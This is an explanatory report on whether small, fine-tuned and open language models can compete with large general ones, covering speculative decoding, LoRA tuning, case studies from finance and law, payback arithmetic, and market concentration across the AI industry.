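*Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If the small model drafts k tokens and the large one accepts each with probability α, a round produces on average

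(1 − α^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − α)

tokens, including the one the large model adds. Dividing this by 1 + k × c, where c is the small model's computation per token as a fraction of the large model's, gives the speed-up. With four drafted tokens and a small model that needs a twentieth of the computation, the formula gives:

| Chance of accepting each token | Tokens per round | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.4 | 2.8 times |
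| 50% | 1.9 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.04 times |

A good drafter predicts a particular large model well. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) argues that the number of tokens accepted per round is a better measure of a drafter than its general ability. A developer would train the drafter by distillation from the large model, and the two models have to run closely together.

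An outsider cannot add a drafter to Claude or GPT, because the large model's owner would have to run it. Outsiders can add one to a large open model, though. The start-up Exstill has designed a chip for small models, and *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes a drafter with 1.7 billion parameters that works with five open models of 80 billion to 2.8 trillion. The simulated speed-up for one user is up to 6.6 times, but nobody has made the chip yet.

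### The argument that small models should do most of an agent's work

Belcak and colleagues go further than any of these arrangements requires. They argue that agents mostly make the same few narrow requests repeatedly, so they should use small models by default and large ones only as exceptions. The argument has three premises.

The first argument is that small models are capable enough, and the evidence is a list of benchmark results. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and writing code, and an 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce beat GPT-4o at calling tools. Many of these results come from the models' own developers, including NVIDIA for two of its model families. Some compare small models with older large models, which shows that small models are improving but not that they are keeping up with large ones.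 Belcak and colleagues reply that owners can fine-tune a small model for its task, let it reason for longer, and break the work into steps so simple that a large model's broader understanding no longer helps.

The second premise is that small models suit agents better. An agent's software expects replies in one exact format, and a small model trained only on that format is less likely to use another. Each call also leaves a record that can be used to train the next version.

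The third is cost. The paper's claim that small models are 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve comes from a survey and three web articles, not a new measurement. The saving is smaller against mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek's R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter model does about a fifth as much arithmetic. Very small models also save less than their size implies. Exstill, which wants to sell an alternative, measured an NVIDIA B300 processor and attributed more than a millisecond per token to software and other overhead, however small the model is.

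Belcak and colleagues also estimate how many of the calls in three open-source agent frameworks a specialised small model could take over:

| Framework | What it does | Replaceable calls |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with agents as manager, engineer and tester | 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows across different services | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates programs through screenshots and simulated clicks | 70% |

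They list the kinds of call each framework makes, judge which ones a small model could handle, and give a percentage. They report no experiment that replaced the calls. The percentages also count calls, which differ in length and price, so replacing 60% of them might save much more or much less than 60% of the cost. Gu and Lin provide a rough check from one system. When Sol worked alone, its subagents accounted for 53% of the cost, and small models could take over that work without reducing the number of tasks completed.

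NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this question. It sells processors to data centres and to people who run models at home, and the paper recommends NVIDIA's own software for serving small models. But NVIDIA also earns money from the large models that the paper argues agents should use less, so its interest does not lie entirely with small models.

Belcak and colleagues invited criticism and promised to publish all of it. NVIDIA's page for these responses has one letter, from July 2025, and a note about a backlog. In the letter, Alexei Novikov agrees with the paper and adds that many financial institutions cannot send personal data or bank secrets to an outside service. He also asks how to answer people who think a single large reasoning model could replace a workflow built from many small steps. Belcak replies that small models can also reason within specialised tasks, and accepts that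 some people favour the single large model.

Supporters of small models have added little evidence on cost. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, recommend small models by default with large ones as a fallback. Their table shows a small model completing tasks for about a ninth of the cost, but they label the values "representative" and tell readers to fill in their own measurements.

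The most useful test of the argument is *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* (Radovič, Canini and Pejović, 2026), which used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated phone apps. When small models worked alone, those with fewer than 5 billion parameters completed at most 5.9% of tasks, and those with fewer than 2 billion completed none. In a second setup, a larger model wrote a program for each task without seeing the user's data. The program ran on the user's device and could send short questions to a small model there, such as whether a message was an invitation.

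Programs that could ask a small model questions succeeded up to 14.9 percentage points more often than programs that had no model to ask. A small model with 2 billion parameters did about as well in this role as a small model with 9 billion. But the larger model worked better when it ran the task directly and could read the data at each step. With Qwen3.6 27B as the larger model, the success rate on the easier tasks was 45.8% for the program alone, 60.7% for the program with a small model to ask, and 81.0% when Qwen ran the task directly.

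The first premise therefore depends on what counts as small. Models that fit on a phone cannot yet run an agent by themselves, but they can answer narrow questions for one. Qwen3.6 27B, which fits on one graphics card, did better than the 122-billion-parameter model in the same test. If a model of that size counts as small, small models can already run some agents, though models as small as Belcak and colleagues had in mind cannot yet do so.

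### Small models as tools for closed agents

In *What comes next with open models* (Interconnects, March 2026), Nathan Lambert thinks open developers should stop trying to match the best closed models and instead build small ones that do one to three tasks extremely well, cheaply enough that a closed agent such as Claude Code would use them as tools.

Any task that an agent repeats tens or hundreds of times is a candidate for a small model. Lambert suggests that a company could run one small model with a set of adapters (small add-on sets of weights), each trained for a different internal job. The small model might be ten times as fast as a closed model and cost a hundredth as much, and it could read private files and send the closed agent only a summary. The right test for such a model would be how much time and computation it saves rather than how it scores on general benchmarks.

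Lambert admits that little of this exists and calls the area "remarkably under-explored". Almost nobody is building the data and training tools for it, and developers still advertise small models with general benchmarks. Gu and Lin have since built a system in which a closed model uses small open models productively, but the small models are general-purpose and the closed model is instructed to use them. Nobody has yet shown a closed agent choosing a specialised open model because it was the best tool available.

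### One laboratory can supply both halves

A laboratory that sells a large model can also make the small one. Claude Code sends some minor jobs to Haiku, Anthropic's small model, and Gu and Lin had to switch this off to measure the cost of Sol alone. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT's router moved users who had reached their limits to OpenAI's mini models, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) describes the current division, with Luna for free users and Sol for paying ones.

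The laboratory also has technical advantages. It can distil the small model directly from the large one's probabilities, run both on the same processors, and train them to work together. It can use speculative decoding inside its own service without telling anybody. Lambert similarly argues that makers of closed products control everything from the weights and tools to the interface, while an open model has to work with everyone else's software.

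Open models have some price advantage because several hosts can compete to sell the same one, but the sums are small. At one host's prices, Qwen3.8-27B added about 10 cents per DeepSWE task to the 70 cents paid to OpenAI. If a laboratory charged five times as much for a small model of its own that did the job equally well, the total would be about $1.21, still far less than the $2.11 for Sol alone. Many customers would accept that to avoid setting up a second supplier. In either case, most of the money goes to the owner of the large model.

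The argument is weaker when the large model is open too. Zhou and colleagues' cascade used a large and a small model from the same developer, but anyone can download both and run them together, so relying on one company did not make the system less open.

In Radovič and colleagues' design, the small model has to run on the user's device rather than a laboratory's servers, because private data must stay on the device. A closed on-device model such as Apple's could answer the same short questions, but an open model would still be needed on devices whose makers don't supply one, and by people who want to change how the model works.

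## Specialised small models against improving general ones

Lambert proposes tools that are small models, each doing one job extremely well. To be worth using, such a tool would have to be better or cheaper at its job than the general model that calls it. It can't be better if the objection's first premise is true, that a general model does every job at least as well as a small one. That premise is most likely to be false for narrow work, because the owner of a small model can train it on the exact job.

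### How fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way as training on a teacher's answers, but people can supply the right answers. Suppose a bank wants a model to sort customers' messages. A developer gives it "My card still hasn't arrived" with the correct label, "delivery", and training raises the probability the model gives to that label. After training on thousands of messages, the model has learned the bank's labels, writes them in the right format, and distinguishes similar ones as the bank does.

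A model stores its weights in large tables called matrices, and full fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original matrix W alone and trains a small addition to it:

new matrix = W + s × B × A,

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. B could have 4,096 rows and 64 columns, and A 64 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 524,000 numbers, about 3% as many. The 64 is the rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

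Developers call the trained addition an adapter. Rosenblat (2026) explains in *When Smaller Models Win*, an article on the website of the technical publisher O'Reilly, that a hosting company can load a customer's adapter onto a base model it already runs for other customers. This weakens the argument that a specialised model with one owner sits idle most of the day. The owner can also move the adapter to another host, and training an adapter is less likely than full fine-tuning to damage the model's other abilities.

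### What tuning adds and what it doesn't

A task suits fine-tuning when its inputs vary little and each has a clear right answer. A few thousand examples can then cover most of the inputs the model will receive, and a program can score every answer. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite a model with 8 billion parameters that outperformed one with 402 billion after other researchers trained it to choose among more than ten thousand software tools.

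Tuning helps very small models most. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a study of models that choose between given options, tuned one model with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, tuning raised the smaller model's score from 22.2% to 60.5%. The larger model already did well without tuning and gained little, except on the business tasks it was trained on.

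At both sizes, the models' improvement was limited to tasks close to the ones they were trained on. Tuning taught them the format and how to tell the options apart, but it couldn't supply the world knowledge they lacked.

*Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on 108 questions held back from training. A model with 3 billion parameters answered 71 of them correctly before tuning and 100 afterwards. The models that improved most had already followed the answer format before tuning, and their mistakes were mainly wrong choices. The smallest models improved but were still limited by their size, and some models got worse on some topics.

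### Models for one field that general models overtook

Sceptics of specialised models usually start with BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg introduced in *BloombergGPT* (2023). Bloomberg trained it from scratch on 708 billion tokens, including financial documents it had collected over many years. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper from a rival open project, put the cost at $2.67 million and warned that such a model would quickly go out of date.

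At its launch, BloombergGPT was well ahead of existing models on financial tasks. Within two months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) reported that GPT-4 beat it on several standard tests without any special training in finance.

The legal software company Harvey had a similar experience. General models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all beat its fine-tuned legal model on BigLaw Bench, a test Harvey had designed, according to *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025) by the investment research firm Sacra. Harvey (2025) reported that seven newer models had passed its original system in less than a year. Those seven ran inside Harvey's software, which accounted for part of their scores. But general models also improved on their own, from about 60% on the test to about 90%, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026).

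*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, explains why extra training on texts from one field adds less every year. When researchers built ConfliBERT, a model trained on texts about political conflict, the best general model of its kind had been trained on about 3.3 billion tokens. Newer ones have been trained on around 2 trillion, including a great deal of writing about conflict. The guide therefore recommends fine-tuning the latest general model on the task instead of training a model on the field's texts.

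A general model can learn a field's vocabulary from the web, but not how one organisation labels its documents. BloombergGPT's advantage came mostly from training on financial text. Such an advantage disappears sooner than one from labelled examples of a particular job.

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, still favour models built for one field. They accept that training on a field's texts alone teaches a small model terminology and facts but not deep reasoning. They want developers to write down the field's concepts and rules in a formal structure, generate exercises from it, and train small models on them. A general-purpose small model would then pass each question to the right specialists. Their best examples, such as the Olympiad problem solver AlphaGeometry, come from mathematics, where the formal rules already existed, whereas in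 medicine or law somebody would first have to write them.

### Tuned models under one billion parameters

*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) reports one of the clearest wins for very small models, on relation extraction. In this task, the model is given a sentence with two names marked in it and has to pick the relation between them, such as "educated at" or "sibling of", from a fixed list.

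The study tuned five open models with between 360 million and 3 billion parameters, using LoRA on up to 200,000 examples each. Seven of the nine tests used news, web pages and encyclopaedia text, and the other two used biographies and fiction. The score, F1, combines the share of real relations that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Parameters | Tuned on the task | General tests | Literary tests |
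|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | Yes | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | Yes | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa | 0.125 billion | Yes | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Secret | No | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Secret | No | 0.66 | 0.53 |

RoBERTa, an older kind of model that classifies text but can't write it, still beat both general models. This suggests that the tuning mattered far more than the model's size or design. A Qwen model six times as large did no better on the general tests.

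The comparison favours the small models in several ways. The general models got an instruction and the list of labels but no examples, and GPT-5.4 ran without extended reasoning. Any answer that did not match a label exactly counted as wrong, and about 13% of GPT-5.4's answers on the literary tests weren't on the list. GPT-4o had labelled the fiction, so the tuned models partly learned to imitate GPT-4o. On the biographies, which people had labelled, the best small model's lead shrank from 43 points to about 8.

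Examples in the prompt don't explain the whole gap, because a Llama model that also saw no examples scored 0.82 on the general tests. Some of the gap probably comes from not knowing the tests' conventions rather than from weaker understanding. On one test, the types of the two names determine the answer, so a lookup table would score 1.00. GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 because it hadn't been told the rule.

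A fair test of size would also fine-tune the large models. Customers can rarely do that, because the companies that sell the strongest closed models have been withdrawing their fine-tuning services. The study therefore compares options that buyers have, though it omits one, a general model with a carefully written prompt and some worked examples.

Small models also fail in odd ways. Two of the 30 tuned versions scored very poorly when given no examples. One scored zero because it wrote out reasoning instead of a label, and the other scored 0.28 because it used labels from the wrong list.

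### Chess

Rosenblat uses chess to argue that the best tool is often not the most general one. ChatGPT and its competitors often make illegal moves a little way into a game, while the dedicated chess program Stockfish beats the best human players.

Stockfish, however, is a search program, not a small language model. A general model that can run software could call Stockfish and play legal, superhuman chess. The example shows that general models benefit from specialised tools, which is consistent with the objection.

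Rosenblat's own experiment, described in a footnote, is more relevant to this question. Rosenblat trained a language model with 15 million parameters on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, to predict a human player's next move. It was right 27% of the time. Rosenblat did not report how often the model's moves were legal, how well it played, or how well a general model would predict the same moves. The experiment shows that one person can train a specialised model at home, but not whether that model beats a general one.

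The article compares other small models with general ones. A 4-billion-parameter model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some web research tests, and another of the same size beat the GPT-5 models in a few simulated salary and purchase negotiations. The win over Sonnet 4.5, which is now retired, fits the sceptics' complaint that specialised models overtake general models that are no longer the best.

### A legal model and a hedge fund's model

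A July 2026 Financial Times article, published in Arabic by Al Bayan as *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟* (Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor, 2026), describes a legal model that improved by almost 40% after tuning and matched frontier models at an eleventh of the cost. It also describes a hedge fund's model that outperformed frontier models.

The legal model came from Harvey and the hosting company Fireworks. They used Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 100 tasks from Harvey's newer Legal Agent Benchmark. Each task requires a piece of legal work based on a set of client documents, and the work passes only if it meets every criterion that experts wrote for the task. Fireworks had Kimi attempt tasks, then tuned it on the attempts that met the criteria.

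| Model | Tasks passed, out of 100 | Cost of the 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | $75 |
| Kimi K2.6 after tuning | 15 | $84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | $954 |
| GLM 5.1 | 12 | $121 |
| GLM 5.1, with Opus 4.7 to consult | 18 | $368 |

The improvement of almost 40% amounts to four more tasks, which could easily be luck. Tuning did not produce the saving, since the untuned Kimi was already cheaper. The figure of one eleventh refers to the cost of running the tasks, but CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's summary, mistook it for a share of the cost of training a frontier model, which would be an enormous sum. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor add that Anthropic released a better Opus only days before the results came out, so the tuned model never held the lead.

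Harvey has since built a stronger version, Harvey Tenet, on Kimi K3. Harvey reports that training almost doubled the number of held-out tasks the model passed, and that Tenet ranks second on the benchmark. The gains carried over to other companies' legal tests, which were not used in training. Harvey trained a rank-64 adapter on about 150 Nvidia B300 processors for two months, or about 216,000 processor-hours. Even at the $2 an hour that Erdil assumes for the older H100, that would cost over $430,000.

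*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, covers six routine jobs, such as deciding whether a news story matters to an investor. Frontier models given a simple instruction were right about half the time. Detailed instructions written by Bridgewater's investors raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and software that rewrites prompts automatically did not raise it further. The best general model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT-5.5, reached 78.2%.

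Bridgewater then tuned Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and reached 84.7% accuracy. The tuned model made 15.3 mistakes per hundred instead of 21.8, or 30% fewer, at about a fourteenth of the cost per task.

Much of the work went into the labels. Bridgewater first bought them from non-experts, and they were often wrong. It trained a model on them anyway and ran the model on the same documents. Its expert investors then judged only the cases where the model and the labels disagreed, which were a small share of the documents.

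Bridgewater used Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the start-up Thinking Machines, which also published the results. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines currently earns its revenue from Tinker, so the company had a reason to choose a case that worked. But unlike Christou and Tsoumakas, Bridgewater gave the general models good instructions before the comparison, which makes the smaller lead it found more convincing.

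### Whether these cases support small models

| Model | Base model | Small | Training material | Compared with untuned general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation extraction | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Yes | Public datasets | More accurate |
| Fireworks' legal model | Kimi K2.6 | No | The model's own successful attempts | About level, far cheaper |
| Harvey Tenet | Kimi K3 | No | Public, synthetic and expert-written legal work | Second on the benchmark |
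| Bridgewater's model | Qwen3-235B | No | Its investors' judgements | More accurate, far cheaper |
| Harvey's firm-knowledge model | Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | Invented client files | About level, far cheaper |

All five started from open weights, so the evidence is strongest for open models. Only Bridgewater trained on knowledge that outsiders can't get, and Harvey says it used no customer data. Qwen3-235B needs about 118 GB of memory even at 4 bits per weight, far more than any consumer graphics card holds, and the Kimi models are much larger. The two cases in the Financial Times therefore show what an organisation can do with an open model, but not that it can do the same with a small one.

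The last row comes closest to a small model with private knowledge. Harvey and the start-up Engram trained Qwen3.8-27B on about 100 million tokens of client files from a fictional law firm. An ordinary model has to search the files again for every question, but this one processed them in advance, generated a million tokens of notes, and learned the contents in training. It used 58% fewer tokens and answered about as well as leading frontier models, at a tenth of the cost per question. A real firm's files change every day, so the model would need continual training.

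A smaller base model, one that fits on a single graphics card, might have been enough for Bridgewater, because sorting documents resembles relation extraction, where a model with half a billion parameters did as well as one with 3 billion. Long legal tasks seem different. In *GRPO Didn't Pass the Bar (But the Harness Did)*, Nguyen and Reilly tried to train a 9-billion-parameter model on Harvey's benchmark. The training fell short, and what worked was the software around the model.

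A specialised small model may keep its lead over general models for longer if it is trained on private rather than public knowledge. An investor can write down some rules for a general model, but much of what makes a story interesting is hard to put into words. Bridgewater found that GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only slightly more accurate on Bridgewater's tasks.

The protection isn't complete. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor note that the big laboratories hire professionals to put this kind of expertise into their training data. They also ask whether employees will want to teach a model that might replace them. Instead of training the model, a firm can also attach relevant private documents to each request, which CMS thinks works well on a smaller scale.

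### How long an advantage must last

Tuning costs money at the start, so the tuned model has to stay worthwhile long enough to earn it back. For example, a firm that spends $30,000 on labels, staff time and training, and saves $4,000 a month compared with paying for a general model, recovers its money in 7.5 months if the saving stays constant.

If the price of the general model falls by a factor of k each year, and the saving falls with it, the saving after t months is 4,000 × k^(−t/12). Adding these up over all future months gives

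total saving = 4,000 × 12 ÷ ln k.

For a fivefold fall, this comes to $48,000 ÷ 1.609 ≈ $29,800, so the firm does not quite recover its $30,000 however long it keeps the model.

| Yearly fall in the general model's price | Saved in the first year | Saved in total | $30,000 recovered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $48,000 | No limit | 7.5 months |
| 1.7-fold | $37,200 | $90,500 | 9 months |
| 3-fold | $29,100 | $43,700 | 13 months |
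| 5-fold | $23,900 | $29,800 | Never |
| 10-fold | $18,800 | $20,800 | Never |

Simple, narrow work probably belongs near the 1.7-fold row, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the easiest scores on a science test. Tuning a small model for such work could therefore still be worthwhile.

The table favours the tuned model because it assumes that the cost of running it falls as fast as the general model's price. Suppose the $4,000 is the difference between a monthly bill of $5,000 for the general model and $1,000 to run the tuned one. If the general model's bill falls to $1,000 over a year and the tuned model's running cost doesn't change, the monthly saving reaches zero after twelve months, and the firm will have saved only $17,800 in total.

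A specialised model that is more accurate than general models can still save a firm money when their tokens get cheaper. At Bridgewater's error rates, a firm that sorts 20,000 documents a month would avoid 1,300 mistakes each month. If each mistake costs $3 of staff time, the firm saves $3,900 a month until a general model becomes equally accurate, so the specialised model has to keep its lead for nearly eight months to recover its cost. Newer models overtook Harvey's original system in less than a year, and the tuned Kimi could no longer take the lead by the time Fireworks published its result.

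When a better open model appears, the firm can tune it on the examples it has already labelled and pay only for the computation, which costs very little for small models. Christou and Tsoumakas trained each of their models under a billion parameters in about 16 hours on one RTX 4090. In a computer that draws 500 watts, that would use about $1.60 of electricity.

This lasts only as long as the task stays the same. If the bank in the earlier example adds a new kind of complaint, the owner of a tuned model usually has to collect more examples and train it again, whereas a general model needs one more line in its instructions.

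## Who makes, hosts and controls the models

A bank that tunes its own model to sort customers' messages still depends on one company for the base model, another for the processor design, and perhaps a third for rented machines. The industry has five layers: chips and data centres, the training of frontier models, the training of open models that others adapt, hosting, and the products people use. A layer with dozens of competitors can depend on one with only a few, so it makes sense to judge market concentration separately for each layer.

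Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 1, two equal sellers score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and ten equal sellers score 0.1. The index does not measure how easily customers could replace the leading seller, which matters as much to anyone worried about control.

### Chips and data centres

The United States has received 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Those two shares give a concentration index by country of 0.72² + 0.10² ≈ 0.53, slightly above the 0.50 that two countries with equal shares would give. The shares are by location rather than ownership, but the biggest spenders are also American. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reports that $745 billion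 of new spending was expected in 2026.

An early lead in hardware doesn't last without constant buying. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held steady, chips sold in the latest twelve months would make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold.

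Small open models slightly reduce dependence on data centres because they can run on phones and laptops that people already own, but this helps only with inference. Training a base model still requires a data centre, and even training Harvey's adapter for legal work used about 150 data-centre processors for two months.

If many more organisations made models, the chip market might become more concentrated. Artzi suggests this gives Nvidia one reason to support open models, because it gains when many organisations train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips.

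### Training frontier models

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Some of this money pays for running models for customers rather than training them, but very few companies can spend on either at that scale.

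*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why the market for AI models might end up with few sellers. Training is a one-off cost, so a company with more customers needs to recover less from each. If a model costs $5 billion to train, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $50 from each, while one with a million customers has to recover $5,000. Korinek and Vipra worry that one company's lead could reinforce itself until rivals gave up. They also worry that AI companies will combine with their suppliers of chips and data, and with the makers of consumer products.

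So far, no single company has come to dominate the market. In September 2023, the first draft of their paper described a single leader, OpenAI's GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons of two models' answers, users preferred the best model to the fourth-best only about 58% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

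Much of that evidence concerns how easily a rich newcomer could enter, and entry has since become more expensive. Anthropic now spends 23 times as much in a quarter as it did in all of 2023.

Small open models limit what the owner of a frontier model can charge, though they don't help anyone train one. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* models what happens when a cheap open competitor appears. Customers who value AI least switch to the competitor, those who value it most stay with the premium model, and the closed company cuts its price for those in between. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* similarly calls open models a "competitive floor", though the foundation exists to promote open software.

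Lower prices also leave less money for training. Lambert writes in Interconnects that if open models ever overtook closed ones, the industry's profits and revenue would plummet, but control over AI would become more stable in the long run.

### Training the open models that others adapt

Most people who use or tune an open model start from a base that somebody else trained. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face in *The ATOM Report*. By March 2026, these models had about 2.04 billion downloads, of which Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million (46%) and Meta's Llama models for 476 million (23%). Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, of about 0.27. Models from Chinese companies accounted for 1.15 billion downloads, American ones for 723 million and European ones for 163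 million.

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of the downloads, and Qwen has 44% of those. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models were downloaded as many times as all the models from six other companies combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. Many users of small models therefore rely heavily on a single developer.

The lead has changed hands quickly, however. Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, the fine-tuned and adapted versions that people upload:

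| Family | Highest share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 57% (December 2023) | 4% or less |
| Llama | 44% (August 2024) | 11% |
| Qwen | 69% (February 2026) | 69% |

Qwen's share was only 1% in January 2024. Developers who build on open models seem willing to switch when a better base model appears, so Qwen could lose its lead as Mistral and Llama did. But someone would first have to pay to train a better model.

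A broader count shows less concentration. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined 851,000 models of every kind on Hugging Face, including image generators. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40 to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply, while the share of developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20% to more than half.

The two studies disagree partly because they credit downloads differently. In a ranking of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues credited each download to whoever uploaded the file. A community that repackages other people's models for LM Studio, a program for running models at home, came first with 16.4% of downloads, while Qwen had 4.6%. Intermediaries like this one compress and adapt models, which almost anyone can do, but few of them could train a replacement for the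 base model.

Many scientists also use Qwen. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers that used a single family of models. Among those that chose an open-weight family, 49.9% used Qwen and 60.5% used Chinese models, including Qwen.

### Hosting

Open models reduce market concentration most in hosting, because any company with suitable processors can run them, while only the developer and its chosen cloud partners sell a closed model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 companies selling access to models at the start of 2025 and 90 by the end. More than 20 of them offered some of the same open models.

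The study found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability. Even so, they accounted for less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, the marketplace for models, throughout 2025. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts their share at 69.1% by mid-2026, excluding tokens from unnamed models. Mozilla reports that eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models in August 2026 were open, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led the ranking by number of requests for 51 weeks.

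Shares of tokens exaggerate how much money has moved. If an open token costs a tenth as much as a closed one, a 69.1% share of tokens corresponds to

(0.691 × 0.1) ÷ (0.691 × 0.1 + 0.309 × 1) ≈ 18%

of spending. Closed companies would still take about four-fifths of the revenue, which pays for training the next models. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to compare models, and its figures leave out ChatGPT and most direct sales by the laboratories.

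Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, at some point in 2025, and a leading model usually kept its place for only a few months. Customers can switch easily because the marketplace gives every model the same interface. But such a marketplace can itself become powerful. OpenRouter takes 5.5% when customers buy credit, and its rankings influence which models developers try. Stripe, a payments company, agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026.

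A person who runs a small model at home needs neither a host nor a marketplace.

### The products people use

Most people use AI through a product such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a shop's customer service, and rarely choose the model behind it. Businesses have more choice but seldom use it. Demirer and colleagues found that in any given month more than half of firms relied on a single model. Most of the others sent over 90% of their requests to one model, which suggests they were only trying out the rest. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and 50% used both. These findings are compatible because a developer can use several models across different projects while each project relies on one.

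Open models let companies build products without depending on a closed laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises about the first 20 pages of a congressional report, gives two large examples. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One of its systems handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

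These companies gained control over the models that their customers don't have. An Airbnb guest cannot keep the model, change it or see its weights. Building a product on an open model therefore doesn't make the product any more open, unless people run the model themselves.

### Whether small models are losing ground

OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that small models' share of use was falling while medium-sized models' share was rising. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla's AI blog, objects that OpenRouter records only the requests that pass through its service. People choose small models largely because they can run them on their own machines, where OpenRouter cannot count them. Mozilla had a reason to stress this gap in the data, because its blog was promoting a Mozilla product that tracks local use.

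Part of the decline may come from the definition of "small." OpenRouter's report called a model small if it had fewer than 15 billion parameters and medium if it had 15 to 70 billion. Qwen3.8-27B counts as medium, although it runs on one graphics card. Some of the shift from small to medium models could be people moving to better models that still fit on their own machines.

Downloads suggest strong demand for small models but are an unreliable guide to use. Automated tests inflate the count by repeatedly downloading small models without anyone reading the output, while a company may download a model once and use it for millions of requests. Lambert and Brand compared new models with the most downloaded ones of similar size, which removes part of the bias towards tiny models. After 60 days, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had almost nine times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model of its size, so interest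 in the largest models people can run at home is high.

OpenRouter's figures are good evidence that small models are becoming less popular as a paid service. Nobody has comparable figures for use at home, and the trend there could be going either way.

Demirer and colleagues also found plenty of demand for models below the frontier. Programmers mostly chose models close to the best available, but people used much weaker ones for translation and role-play. For many uses, people did not seem to find a frontier model's extra ability worth its price.

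### Who pays for open models

A company that publishes a model bears almost all the cost, while everyone who uses it benefits. Interconnects notes that the developer recovers some of that cost because outside improvements make its later models cheaper to build. But any host can sell the same model, which limits what the developer can charge.

Lambert finds that few businesses have a clear financial reason to publish open models. Nvidia does, because people who build on them buy its processors. Meta once did too, according to Korinek and Vipra, because giving Llama away did not undercut its advertising business and it had entered the market too late to sell a leading model. Llama's licence still excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Lambert thinks a strategy like Meta's is hard to sustain when competing costs billions of dollars. Meta has released few models in the past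 year, and Llama's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

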